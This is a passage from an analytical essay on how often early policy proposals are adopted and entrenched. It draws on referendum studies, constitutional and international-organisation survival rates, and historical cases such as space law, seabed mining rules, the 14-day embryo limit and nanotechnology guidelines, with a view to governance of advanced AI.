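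According to Freitas-Groff, the explanation that best fits his data is a decline in salience, or public attention. A policy reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. After the vote, interest returns to normal, and few people are willing to spend years repealing a law or reviving a defeated one. As this explanation predicts, persistence was weaker for policies that affected many people directly or had already received a lot of news coverage before the election.

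He found no evidence that people came to like a policy after it passed, or that policies created their own support over time. This is a problem for the fourth premise in the case for entrenchment, which says that rules become hard to change because the people who gain from them defend them. That sometimes happens, as with the permanent members of the UN Security Council, but in his data inattention seems to be the more common reason. The difference matters a lot in practice, because a rule that survives through inattention may fall easily once somebody campaigns against it, without critics having to defeat the people who benefit from it.

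Like other survival figures, the 80% is only an upper limit on entrenchment. But Freitas-Groff concludes that many policies are in place, or not in place, for reasons unrelated to what voters now want. The surviving policies are also still in operation, unlike Connecticut's forgotten resolution on world government.

Freitas-Groff found suggestive evidence, for taxes and for legislation in Congress, that the effect was weaker where politicians could compromise on the details. Policies that failed there often passed later in a weaker form. Negotiators returning to a treaty draft can easily adjust a threshold or a budget share, but it is harder to find a middle position on whether an organisation should exist at all.

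Freitas-Groff's main results come from American states, whose voting rules suit this method unusually well. He found a similar pattern in smaller samples from Congress and from referendums abroad, and Stanford IRISS's *Zach Freitas-Groff* describes these findings as a replication of the main result. The findings also come from close votes, but many important rules pass easily, as the UN Charter did in the US Senate. A later version of the paper adds a simulation in which the effect after 100 years is about a quarter smaller for policies with more than 55% support, because popular policies that fail at first are more likely to pass eventually.

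In *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) used the same method as Freitas-Groff to study local votes on land conservation, and concluded that towns often reverse an initial defeat. Towns where a referendum narrowly failed later passed about 0.28 more referendums than towns where one narrowly passed. That is one extra victory for every three or four narrow defeats, which is similar to the share of narrow losers that eventually passed in Freitas-Groff's data. Both studies suggest that a second attempt has a fair chance but that most defeats last.

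People who write proposals may care more about the effect of a whole campaign than the effect of a close vote. He estimates that winning a close vote on a policy already on the ballot raises its chance of being in effect later by about 40 percentage points, while a successful campaign to put it on the ballot and pass it raises that chance by about 60. The campaign has a larger effect because without it there might have been no vote and no later attempts. The 60-point estimate relies on a fairly strong assumption that passing a policy has the same effect on the first attempt as on later ones. If the estimate is roughly right, the few people who decide which policies to pursue greatly influence which ones exist decades later.

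### Organisations and constitutions

Plans for advanced AI often call for new international organisations, which are less durable than American state policies. In *Death of International Organizations*, Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020) traced intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2015 and found that more than a third had ceased to exist.

Many international economic organisations survive but do very little. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Julia Gray (2018) looked for signs of real activity in these organisations and classed only about half as alive. About a tenth were dead, and nearly two-fifths were "zombies", which kept operating but made little progress towards their goals. Counting every organisation that formally exists would give a survival rate of about 90%, far above the share that were doing their job. Zombies are similar to laws that are no longer enforced, although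 they still cost their members money.

National constitutions have shorter lives. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton estimated that about half of the constitutions written since 1789 last no more than 19 years and only about a fifth reach the age of 50. If the risk of ending were the same every year, it would be −ln(S)/t, where S is the share surviving after t years. This gives about 3.6% a year for constitutions, about sixteen times the 0.22% for the policies that narrowly passed in Freitas-Groff's study. The risk actually tends to fall with age, but that would not close such a large gap.

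Coups, revolutions and defeats in war often end constitutions, but the American states have seen very few of these since 1900. A new constitution also usually keeps many provisions of the old one, so most provisions last longer than the constitution they were part of. Plans for governing the world after AGI would have to survive similar upheavals, so the record of constitutions may be more relevant to them than the record of state laws.

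Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton also found that constitutions tend to last longer when they are easier to amend, because politicians can adapt them instead of replacing them. A constitution that has lasted a century may therefore have been amended many times.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that people publish 1,000 proposals and that governments adopt them at the rate for bills in Congress. Of these, 35 would be adopted. If adopted proposals last as well as the narrow winners in state referendums, about 28 would still be in force a century later:

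1,000 × 0.035 × 0.8 = 28

On these figures, the probability that a proposal becomes entrenched is at most 2.8%, and there are about 34 unadopted proposals for every one that lasts. If adopted proposals lasted only as long as national constitutions do, about 7 would remain after 50 years. The example combines rates from very different groups, so it illustrates the method and does not predict anything about AI.

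The result looks different for a whole field. If 50 proposals each have a 3.5% chance of adoption and their fates are independent, the chance that at least one is adopted is

1 − (1 − 0.035)^50 ≈ 83%

The chance that at least one is adopted and also lasts is about 76%.

Real proposals are less independent than this because some are copies of others. According to the US Senate's page on constitutional amendments, members commonly introduce several identical resolutions on a popular subject, partly because of limits on the number of cosponsors. If the 50 proposals were 5 texts introduced ten times each, and all copies of a text succeeded or failed together, the chance of at least one adoption would fall from 83% to about 16%.

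Proposals also depend on the same events. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a crisis that makes governments willing to act, and each proposal has a 35% chance of adoption in a crisis and no chance otherwise. The average chance for each proposal is still 3.5%, but the chance that at least one is adopted is now only about 10%. In a crisis, governments would adopt more than 17 of the 50 on average. This better describes a field that depends on a policy window, a short period in which large changes become possible.

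If the 50 proposals compete for a single place, their average chance of adoption can be at most 2%, however good the drafts are. They cannot each have a 3.5% chance, because the chances would add up to 175%. Each additional competing proposal lowers the average unless it also makes governments more likely to adopt one.

### Which past cases to count

The formula's accuracy depends on the choice of reference class, because passage rates vary widely, even among American state legislatures. According to *Describing the Data*, about a quarter of bills pass where one party controls the legislature, compared with about 10% where control is split. FiscalNote (2025) reported 2025 passage rates ranging from 74% in Colorado to 0.1% in Massachusetts, where the legislature was still in session.

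Much of that range comes from who can submit a bill. Colorado limits how many bills each legislator may introduce, so legislators have to choose the ones they care about most. Massachusetts lets any resident file a bill through a legislator. Publishing a proposal for governing AI is even easier because it doesn't require a legislator, which suggests that a low share of these proposals are adopted.

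Bills also differ from early blueprints for an unknown future in ways that make 3.5% too high a rate for the blueprints. Like the state measures on AI personhood, a bill in Congress already has a legislator behind it. It is also in legal form, usually deals with a problem that voters already have, and can be adopted by a body that already exists. Many of the bills that pass are routine, such as those that fund existing programmes or rename a post office. However, legislators introduce some bills only to please supporters and never expect them to pass, which lowers the overall rate.

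Most early proposals are also missing from any count. Burstein and his co-authors complained that research on Congress concentrates on bills that passed, on controversial subjects and on the last stages of the process. Lists of famous early successes have the same survivorship bias, which affects both parts of the formula. Historians forget proposals that no one adopted, which makes adoption seem more common than it was, and adopted rules that soon disappeared, which makes rules seem more durable than they were. Freitas-Groff's study largely avoids the second error because it starts from the original votes and follows both the proposals that passed and those that failed.

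Official counts can miss many proposals and so overstate the adoption rate. For U.S. constitutional amendments, researchers at Harvard built a database that includes proposals from petitions, party platforms, magazines and speeches as well as from Congress. Leubsdorf reports that it has nearly 23,000 entries, about twice the official count, which would cut the adoption rate from 0.23% to about 0.12%. Even this database includes only proposals that were written down and preserved. There is no comparable list of think-tank reports, conference papers or blog posts about future technologies.

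An average can also hide large differences between serious proposals and the rest. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 proposals are serious and have a 26% chance each, while the other 900 have a 1% chance. Governments would still adopt 35 in total, or 3.5%, but no individual proposal would have a 3.5% chance. Nearly every author would put their own proposal among the 100, so it is safer to rely on evidence that other people can check, such as signs of institutional uptake.

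It seems reasonable to start by assuming that between 0.1% and 1% of detailed treaty blueprints with no official sponsor are adopted. This is a judgement based on the record of constitutional amendments, and nobody has measured the rate directly. If the organisations created by adopted blueprints did as well as those in Gray's study, about half would be active and many of the rest would exist mainly on paper.

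## Rules written before the technology arrived

A treaty on advanced AI would be more like rules written for technologies that did not exist yet or that hardly anyone could use than like most bills, which deal with problems voters already have. There are well-documented examples of such rules for space, the deep seabed, embryo research and nanotechnology. These cases are too few to give a base rate, but unlike counts of bills, they show what happens to an early rule when the technology arrives.

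### Space law before spaceflight

Lawyers were writing about space 47 years before anything reached orbit. Emile Laude, a Belgian, argued in 1910 that spaceflight would need its own law. Vladimir Mandl, a lawyer in Pilsen, published a 48-page book on the subject in 1932. Mandl thought that whoever launched a spacecraft should pay for damage to outsiders even if they were not at fault, because the public and the courts would know so little about the technology. In 1971, governments put a similar rule for damage on the ground into a UN convention.

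*Concepts of Space Law Before Sputnik* (Doyle, 1997) shows that many other ideas in the UN's space treaties were in print before the first satellite, Sputnik, went up in October 1957. In 1949 a British engineer, R. A. Smith, wrote in a letter to a journal that the Moon was the common heritage of man, 18 years before Pardo used nearly the same phrase about the seabed. Oscar Schachter, a UN lawyer, argued in 1951 that no country should own outer space, just as none owns the high seas. Carlo Musto proposed in 1956 that every country should help space crews in trouble and release them promptly.

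This is weaker evidence of influence than it seems, because other early writers had proposed such different rules that almost any treaty would have matched somebody's proposal. The Soviet scholar Korovin thought a country could defend itself against flights over its territory at any height. John Cobb Cooper, an American expert on air law, wanted sovereignty to reach as far as the Earth's gravity. Mandl expected countries to fight in space, while Joseph Kroell wanted to ban even studies of how to do so.

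The early writers also rarely read each other. Doyle found that almost nobody before 1950 cited work on space law in another language, and that language barriers and poor access to the literature were still a problem when the UN began drafting. Mandl read more widely, but this does not show that the UN's drafters had read him.

Governments ignored some proposals completely. In 1955 a lawyer named Aaronson urged them to hold a conference on where airspace ends before anyone launched a satellite, but they never did. When the United States and the Soviet Union announced their satellite plans that year, no country objected to the satellites passing overhead, which settled in practice whether satellites could fly over other countries, without a treaty. Two other proposals never became law. Wilfred Jenks suggested in 1956 that the UN should have sovereignty over all unoccupied land on the Moon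 and the planets. Andrew Haley, an American lawyer, went further with "Metalaw", which Radulescu's *Making Outer Space Legal* describes as a law for dealings between all beings in the universe.

### From a resolution to a treaty

The path from proposal to law is much easier to follow from December 1961, when the UN General Assembly approved a resolution stating that outer space and celestial bodies were free for all states to explore and not subject to national appropriation. The Institute of International Law (1963), a private association of scholars, then proposed principles for a future treaty or declaration, the first of which ruled out "any kind of appropriation".

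The UN General Assembly's *Declaration of Legal Principles Governing the Activities of States* (1963) kept the narrower word "national" but made the ban more detailed. No country could acquire any part of space by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or in any other way. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty repeats this ban almost word for word (United Nations, 2002). The main change was to mention the Moon by name. The link between the Baruch Plan and the IAEA lacks this kind of documentary evidence.

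The choice of adjective still matters. A company that mined ice on the Moon and sold it would find it very hard to defend itself under the Institute's wording. Under the treaty, its lawyers can argue that a company is not a nation, or that taking minerals is different from claiming land. The first argument is weaker than it sounds, because Article VI makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorise and supervise them.

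Some provisions of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty were further ahead of the technology than others. Satellites had been in orbit for almost ten years and robots had landed on the Moon, so the ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit dealt with something the superpowers could nearly do. The rule on appropriation was much further ahead, because nobody could yet occupy any part of the Moon, let alone mine it.

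The first test of the Outer Space Treaty came in November 1969, four months after the first Moon landing, when the US Congress required astronauts on missions funded entirely by the American government to plant the American flag and no other. Doyle (2010) reports in *A Concise History of Space Law* that Congress, in deference to the treaty, added a disclaimer that the flag was a symbolic gesture and not a claim of sovereignty. The disclaimer was easy to add, but it shows that legislators took the treaty's ban on such claims seriously when they had the best opportunity to ignore it.

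### Who may keep what they mine?

The United States first seriously tried to settle the question of mining in 2015, when Congress gave American citizens the right to own and sell what they extract from the Moon or an asteroid. Congress again stated that the United States was not claiming sovereignty. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. The Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding American principles from 2020, state that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation under Article II. Jardine reports in *Lunar Takes #2* that by 2026, 76 countries had signed the Accords and 13 states had joined the rival International Lunar Research Station, led by China and Russia.

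Governments still base their arguments about lunar mining on a sentence that diplomats settled in 1963. They disagree about what it means, but they have consistently tried to fit their plans to the text instead of rejecting it.

The UN is now trying to agree on an interpretation. Its Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities has been drafting recommended principles and aims to reach consensus by 2027, its chair reported in April 2026 (United Nations, *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*). The group planned up to six extra meetings and held the first on 24 September, according to *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (Ünüvar, 2026). Progress is slow. In July 2025, the opening sentence of the group's *Initial Draft Set of Recommended Principles for Space Resource Activities* (2025) still had brackets around the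 word "exclusively", because members had not agreed whether to limit mining to "exclusively peaceful purposes" or to "peaceful purposes".

Some governments do not want a new treaty. At the April session, one delegation that was planning a lasting presence on the Moon said that "we do not need further legally binding agreements", according to the United Nations transcript. Others want stricter rules before mining starts. *Don't turn the moon into the Wild West, scientists warn* (Pultarova, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a group of researchers called for a moratorium on industrial exploitation of the Moon because they feared irreversible damage.

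Forethought had expected major new agreements on space by around 2027. Non-binding principles would fall well short of that, and even those are uncertain. The UN space committee decides everything by consensus and has grown from 18 members in 1958 to 110. Martinez (2026) recounts in *COPUOS at a turning point* that delegates at its June 2026 session could not agree on the committee's own report or on whether to hold a summit for the treaty's 60th anniversary. They also argued over whether documents should use the term "developing countries", which the United States had rejected.

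Leaving the treaty is easy by comparison. A country only has to give a year's notice, and an amendment binds only the countries that accept it, so the treaty's survival owes little to legal barriers. Orbital Radar's *Space Policy & Regulation* counts 118 parties. Many of their governments are probably content with the treaty, and those that would prefer something else have no realistic way to get 110 others to agree on a replacement. Only the difficulty of agreeing on a replacement would make the treaty entrenched, and it is hard to tell how much each reason contributes.

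### The Moon Agreement

The Moon Agreement came from the same UN committee as the Outer Space Treaty, twelve years later, but few countries joined it. The Outer Space Treaty took effect less than nine months after it opened for signature, although it needed the approval of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. The Moon Agreement needed ratification by any five countries, which took four and a half years. The United Nations' *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* lists 17 parties. India and France signed in the 1980s but never ratified it, and India has since landed on the Moon.

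The 1979 Moon Agreement declares the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind. Its drafters knew they could not yet write good mining rules, so the parties only promised to create an international system when mining was "about to become feasible". This system would share the benefits fairly, with special consideration for countries that had contributed to exploring the Moon. Forethought has proposed space rules with a similar trigger. Postponing the details did not win the Moon Agreement wide support, because many governments disliked the common heritage principle that the eventual rules would have to follow.

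The superpowers may never have been very serious about the agreement. McGill University's *The Moon Agreement* cites an American intelligence memorandum from September 1971 that called the Soviet draft "largely a time consumer" for the UN committee and said the United States would support it. If that description was right, the two governments wanted to keep other countries busy with a harmless text. But the memorandum is one agency's view of a draft written eight years before the final version, and Argentina, Poland and France had started the discussion in 1969 for their own reasons. The memorandum casts doubt on the superpowers' motives in 1971 but does not explain why they rejected the text in 1979.

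In January 2023, less than six months after signing the Artemis Accords, Saudi Arabia gave notice that it was leaving the Moon Agreement. No country had withdrawn from a UN space treaty before. The McGill commentary suggested that the agreement might not survive another departure, such as Australia's or Mexico's, and predicted that its fate would be clear by January 2024, when the Saudi withdrawal took effect. Australia and Mexico were still parties a year after that date, and nobody has set up the mining system the agreement calls for.

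The Moon Agreement has almost no practical force, but a failed rule can apparently still influence policy by giving a powerful government something to oppose, an effect the agreement's supporters did not want. In 2020 President Trump issued an executive order rejecting it, partly because uncertainty about its status had discouraged companies from investing. The Artemis Accords also endorse the other four UN space treaties by name and leave this one out.

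### Mining the seabed

Three weeks after the Outer Space Treaty took effect, Arvid Pardo of Malta gave the speech that began the negotiations on seabed mining. Much of the Pacific floor is covered in nodules, potato-sized lumps of rock that contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. Pardo told a UN committee that the nodules held enough copper to last 6,000 years at the world's rate of use at the time. He estimated that an international agency could earn about $6 billion a year by 1975, and wanted most of the money to go to poor countries.

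Pardo's optimism was common at the time. Several companies tested mining equipment in the Pacific in the 1970s. In 1974 the CIA sent a huge ship to raise a sunken Soviet submarine, under the cover story that Howard Hughes was using it to collect nodules. For a while, the story made the industry look more advanced than it was.

In 1970 the General Assembly declared the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind, without a single vote against. Governments then spent nine years negotiating the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which they adopted in 1982 by 130 votes to 4. Its mining rules were extraordinarily detailed for an industry that did not exist:

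- A company that wanted a mining site had to propose two of similar value. A new International Seabed Authority would keep one of them for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise.
- Companies could be forced to sell their technology to the Enterprise.
- A formula based on demand for nickel limited how much all the mines could produce, so that they would not ruin countries with mines on land.
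- Fifteen years after commercial mining began, a conference would review the whole system and could change it even for countries that disagreed.

President Reagan refused to sign the Convention because of these rules, and Britain and West Germany also stayed out. Almost all the countries that ratified it over the next decade were developing ones. In November 1993 the Convention reached the 60 ratifications it needed to take effect a year later, but most of the countries that could fund the Authority or mine the seabed had not ratified it.

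Governments then rewrote the rules. In July 1994 the General Assembly approved a new agreement on the Convention's mining provisions by 121 votes to none. The agreement dropped the production limits, the compulsory sale of technology and the powerful review conference. It required the Enterprise to begin with joint ventures and guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined. It was formally an agreement to "implement" the Convention, but it overrides the original text wherever the two conflict. This allowed governments to avoid the Convention's amendment procedure. Most industrial countries then joined, although the US Senate has never approved the treaty.

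The seabed case is better evidence that people can revise early rules than that such rules are powerful, although it is often cited to show their power. Nobody had mined the seabed commercially by 1994, so no company had built a business around the production limits and no country depended on income from them. The forecasts behind the limits had also proved wrong. Metal prices had been low for years, and a sudden large supply of nickel from the ocean seemed very unlikely.

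The broader choices lasted. Negotiators in 1994 could change almost everything except the assumption that an international body would be in charge. The International Seabed Authority opened in Jamaica that year and still decides who may explore the international seabed. Companies still give up part of the area they apply for or, for some minerals, offer the Authority a share in a joint venture. The principle of common heritage is still in force and now applies to about 170 parties.

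A 1994 clause that has already caused trouble gives the International Seabed Authority two years to finish its regulations once a country announces that it wants to start mining. If the regulations are not ready by then, the Authority must still consider applications. Nauru used this clause in June 2021 on behalf of a company it sponsored. The Authority missed the July 2023 deadline, and its members still had not agreed on regulations when they met in July 2025. By then, nearly 40 governments wanted a ban or a pause on mining.

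The more serious challenge comes from the United States. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters, and a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company applied within days. The legal basis is a 1980 law that Congress passed as a temporary measure until the United States joined a treaty. It never joined, so the law stayed in force, though it attracted little attention for decades. In January 2026 the government also let companies apply for exploration and commercial mining at the same time. The Authority objects that nobody may mine the international seabed without its approval, and the United States replies that it is not a party to the Convention.

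Both sides therefore rely on rules written before the industry existed. In 2020 the American law could easily have passed for a dead letter, like Connecticut's resolution on world government, but it later proved useful. If American permits lead to large-scale mining, the international system could lose much of its influence without any government repealing it.

### Fourteen days

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in England in July 1978. Less than a year later, an ethics board advising the US government suggested that scientists not keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days, by which time an embryo in the womb has normally finished implanting. The government never acted on the board's report, and the board ceased to exist in 1980.

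A British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed the same limit in 1984, for a different reason. A faint line called the primitive streak appears in the embryo at about 15 days, and after that the embryo can no longer split into twins. Anne McLaren, the committee's expert on embryos, argued that this was when an individual began to develop. The committee may have borrowed the number from the Americans, or the biology could have led both groups to it. Warnock defended a fixed number of days partly because it was easy to check, and admitted that a somewhat earlier or later limit would also have been possible.

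At the time, no laboratory could keep an embryo alive for anything close to two weeks. The main political question was whether to allow research on embryos at all. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 in favour of a bill from Enoch Powell that would have banned it, and opponents stopped the bill only by using up the available time. In 1990 the Commons voted by 364 to 193 to allow research, and the 14-day limit became law in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act.

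Countries including Canada, Australia, Spain and the Netherlands passed the same 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the lab, and others put it in official guidelines. For about 25 years it barely restricted research, because the embryos died long before day 14. In May 2016 two teams, one in Cambridge and one in New York, reported that they had kept human embryos alive for 12 to 13 days and had stopped because of the rule. So the limit constrained scientists as soon as they could reach it, even in New York, where no federal law required them to stop.

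Many scientists then asked for a longer limit because they know little about the third and fourth weeks of development, when the first organs begin to form and many miscarriages and birth defects originate. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed research on human embryos beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited experiments. It did not set a new limit, but advised countries to discuss the question publicly before allowing such research.

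The society has no legal authority, so its decision matters mainly where there is no statute, as in much of the United States. Elsewhere the law has hardly changed. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a 28-day limit in 2023, and Britain's fertility regulator supported the same limit in 2024. But the British limit is still 14 days, and only Parliament can change it. The 14-day rule is a clear case of entrenchment by the definition used so far, since it binds researchers, and both the main scientific society and a national regulator have asked for a more flexible rule.

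The 14-day limit has lasted better than the definitions around it. Britain's 1990 Act described an embryo as the product of fertilisation, but cloning produces an embryo without fertilisation. In November 2001 a British court ruled that the Act did not cover cloned embryos, and Parliament banned cloning babies within about three weeks. Higher courts later overturned the ruling. Scientists can now also grow structures from stem cells that closely resemble early embryos. Australian regulators decided in 2021 that one type counted as an embryo under their broader definition, while Britain does not treat such models as embryos. If the models become good enough, researchers might use them to study the third week of development without breaking the 14-day rule or needing it changed.

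### Guidelines for machines nobody has built

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described molecular machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. One danger was that such machines might escape and consume the natural world to make more copies. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, held a workshop in 1999 to draft safety guidelines and published them the next year.

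The main rule in Foresight's guidelines was that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Designers could ensure this by making the machines depend on a fuel that does not occur in nature, or on instructions broadcast from outside. The guidelines also discouraged any design that could evolve. Foresight kept revising them until 2006 and added scorecards for companies and governments to assess their own conduct.

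No government or company adopted the guidelines as binding policy. The best evidence that they had any influence is an American law of December 2003, which ordered a study of whether nanotechnology needed safety standards and put self-replicating machines first on a list of topics. Christine Peterson, Foresight's president, had testified to Congress about the bill that April. But the same worry had been in the newspapers since 2000, when the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote a famous article about it, so Congress may not have got the idea from the guidelines. The resulting study, in 2006, concluded that nobody could reliably predict what such machines would be able to do and recommended more experiments.

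Even Drexler, the guidelines' best-known supporter, stopped expecting anyone to need the design that their main rule addressed. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that factories could make things with molecular precision without any machine that copied itself independently, and that such a machine would be pointless as well as dangerous.

Meanwhile, companies were selling a different kind of nanotechnology, mostly tiny particles in products such as sunscreen and paint. Governments had no use for rules on replicators and wrote new rules for these particles. Since 2013, for instance, cosmetics companies in the European Union have had to label ingredients that contain nanoparticles.

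It may be too early to call the guidelines a failure. Forethought still counts atomically precise manufacturing among the dangerous technologies that an intelligence explosion could bring, and points to living cells as proof that some version is possible. Nobody has had a reason to consult the guidelines so far, but officials might if the technology arrives, as they eventually did with Coase's plan for radio frequencies.

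### The cases side by side

| Proposal | Adopted? | Lasted? | Binding when the technology came? | Revised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jenks's plan for UN sovereignty over the Moon (1956) | No | – | – | – |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Yes | Yes | Yes on claims to territory; disputed on mining | Never amended, but governments reinterpret it |
| Moon Agreement (1979) | Yes, by a few countries | Formally | No | No |
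| Seabed mining rules (1982) | Yes | In part | Disputed, as the United States stayed out | Yes, in 1994 |
| 14-day limit (1979 and 1984) | Yes, in many countries | Yes | Yes, from 2016 | Scientific guidelines in 2021, but not British law |
| Nanotechnology guidelines (2000) | No | – | It has not come | Only by their authors |

Four of the six were adopted, a far higher rate than the one suggested earlier for treaty blueprints without an official sponsor. The difference is mainly due to survivorship bias, which also affects other lists of well-known cases. The nanotechnology guidelines are a rare failure that people remember, because those who worry about AI often know Drexler's work.

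Doyle's bibliography gives some idea of how many proposals are missing. It lists about 30 authors who wrote about space before Sputnik, and only Jenks has a row in the table. If the table included the others and counted their proposals as not adopted, the adoption rate would fall from four in six to about four in 35, or 11%. Even that is too high, because the table would still include only the best-known proposals from the other three fields. But some of the space authors' ideas did end up in the treaties, whether or not the drafters had read them.

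The table also over-represents technologies that arrived, or at least came close enough for governments to negotiate about them. People have surely written rules for many inventions that never worked, but hardly anyone has counted those rules.

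## Which conditions make early proposals stick

An American board and a British committee proposed the 14-day limit on embryo research within five years of each other, but only the British proposal became law. The British government published consultation papers on the committee's Warnock report, drafted a bill and got it through Parliament. Scientists in both countries had much the same evidence. Abortion politics made the subject harder in Washington, but the House of Commons was hostile at first too. The outcomes probably differed in large part because British officials kept working on the proposal for six years.

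Researchers often attribute the success of new policies to this kind of official work, a coalition of early supporters, or a shortage of serious alternatives. Timing also matters. These explanations are plausible, but each has at least one clear counterexample.

### Institutional uptake

A proposal is more likely to last when an organisation takes it over as its own work, because most objections come after publication. Somebody has to redraft the text to meet them, raise the proposal at the right meeting, and still be there years later when a minister asks for options. An outside author can seldom do any of this. *Constructivism and Peaceful Change* similarly argues that the ideas that helped to end the Cold War spread through liberal internationalist groups in the West and inside the Soviet Union.

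International commissions are a useful test because they start with advantages that most authors lack. Governments, foundations or UN agencies pay for them, former presidents and ministers often chair them, and professional staff do the research. *Commission Diplomacy* (Evans, 2013) lists 36 that reported between 1969 and 2009. Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, was closely involved in six of them. He thinks a few fundamentally changed international debate, while others vanished completely.

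Evans gives clear examples of a direct effect on policy for only about six of the 36, or one in six. This is somewhat below the rate at which House measures with majority sponsorship become law. Some of these effects are modest. In 1969 Lester Pearson's commission proposed that rich countries give 0.7% of their national income in aid. Governments have accepted this goal ever since, but only four countries reached it in 2024. A commission on nuclear weapons that Evans co-chaired set detailed targets in 2009, and he reports that many governments considered them an important guide. One target was to reduce the world's stock to 2,000 warheads by 2025, but there were about 12,000 that year.

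The best-known success is the commission on environment and development led by the Norwegian politician Gro Harlem Brundtland, which reported in 1987. It made "sustainable development" the standard phrase in environmental policy and led to the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Conservation organisations had already used the phrase in a joint strategy in 1980. Evans also credits the commission with helping to establish the treaty that protects the ozone layer. But governments began negotiating that treaty in December 1986, before the report came out, and signed it five months after publication, so the report can't have contributed much.

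A Policy Options review of a book on these commissions quotes contributor Heather Smith, who doubts that popularising sustainable development has fundamentally changed the state of the world. Another contributor, Edward Luck, thinks commissions have had more effect on how people think about global problems than on particular policies. On this evidence, even the most successful commission mainly supplied vocabulary, which governments can accept without giving up much.

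In 2001 a commission sponsored by Canada proposed a "responsibility to protect", meaning that other countries have a responsibility to step in if a government fails to protect its people from mass atrocities. The attacks of 11 September came just before the commission's report was published and diverted attention from it. Evans, who co-chaired the commission, writes that the report "would almost certainly have sunk without trace" if he had not happened to join a UN panel on collective security in 2004. The panel reported to the Secretary-General, and Evans could argue for the idea as a member. Governments endorsed the responsibility to protect at a UN summit in 2005.

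The summit endorsed a weaker version of the responsibility to protect than the commission had proposed. It left out the commission's suggested criteria for using force and its request that the permanent members of the Security Council hold back their vetoes in such cases. The Security Council invoked the idea when it authorised intervention in Libya in March 2011, but Russia and China vetoed a resolution on Syria that October. So the responsibility to protect is now official language, but it does little to constrain a permanent member that disagrees.

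The Commission on Global Governance did much worse with similar advantages. Its sponsors included Sweden, the Netherlands and Norway, and its 28 members included a Swedish prime minister. Its 1995 report covered almost every international problem, from business ethics to the structure of the Security Council. Evans calls it almost a byword for wishful thinking. It proposed a UN forum for civil society, but even the campaign groups that would have gained seats hardly responded. One of the few recommendations that had an effect was that business should contribute more to good governance, which Kofi Annan turned into the UN's voluntary Global Compact for companies.

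Evans blames such failures mostly on vague or overly broad aims, poor follow-up and bad timing. He found no sign that the sponsor's identity mattered. Institutional uptake could still matter, because paying for a report is different from adopting its proposals. Canada's sponsorship got the responsibility to protect into print, but it took a panel inside the UN to get it onto the summit's agenda. Evans is describing his own success and may overrate his part in it, though it would have been more flattering to say that the report succeeded on its merits.

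Private organisations can also decide which proposals get this far. In *Lost Causes* (2014), the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that a few leading organisations, such as Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross, largely decide which new causes get an international hearing, because smaller groups, donors and governments follow their lead. Staff at these leading organisations considered the merits of a cause, but also how taking it up would affect their relations with other organisations.

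Autonomous weapons were one of Carpenter's cases. In 2009, a few academics founded a committee to press for limits on them, but large organisations gave it little attention. Human Rights Watch called for a ban in November 2012. An international campaign began five months later, and governments started discussing the subject in Geneva in 2014. The idea changed little between 2009 and 2014, but it gained a larger sponsor. However, sponsorship may partly reflect a cause's prospects, since leading organisations prefer causes they think can win.

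A proposal that gets taken up may still not be adopted. By the end of 2025 governments had no treaty on autonomous weapons, and the United States and Russia opposed a binding one. The Baruch Plan failed even though the American government fully supported it. A sponsor can also drop a proposal it has taken up. In 1995 Australia set up a commission on eliminating nuclear weapons, but a new government elected the next year effectively disowned the commission's report. One member, the retired American general Lee Butler, did more than anyone else to keep its findings in circulation.

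### Early movers and indispensable states

An early-mover coalition is a group of states, firms or organisations that commits to a proposal before most others have taken a position. Its members can praise those who join and criticise those who don't, and they make the proposal look normal. In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how international norms (shared standards of behaviour) spread this way. Campaigners first persuade a few governments one at a time. Once enough governments have joined, the others follow quickly, often without much domestic pressure.

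Finnemore and Sikkink's main example was women's suffrage. It took from 1848, when American campaigners met at Seneca Falls, until 1930 for 20 countries to adopt it, but another 48 did so in the next 20 years. They suggested that such a tipping point rarely comes before about a third of all countries have accepted a norm, but they called this a tentative hypothesis and admitted that nobody could explain why.

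A model published by the sociologist Mark Granovetter in 1978 shows why tipping points are hard to predict. Suppose there are 100 countries, and each will join a treaty once a certain number of others have joined. One country needs no others, one needs 1, one needs 2, and so on up to 99. The first country joins, which brings in the second, then the third, until all 100 have joined. But if the country that needed 1 other instead needs 2, the first country joins and nobody follows. The treaty then has 1 member instead of 100, although the two groups of countries are almost identical. A government that joins early for its own reasons can therefore greatly affect how many others join, though usually nobody can tell beforehand which government that will be.

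Which countries support a norm matters more than how many do. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if a norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state. In the campaign against landmines, about 60 governments, roughly a third of the total, supported a ban by May 1997. Britain and France, which both produced mines, began supporting the ban that summer, and more than 120 countries signed the treaty in December. The ban spread even though the United States did not join.

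However, Russia never joined either. Its support was not needed to adopt the ban, but its absence later made the ban harder to keep. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the treaty.

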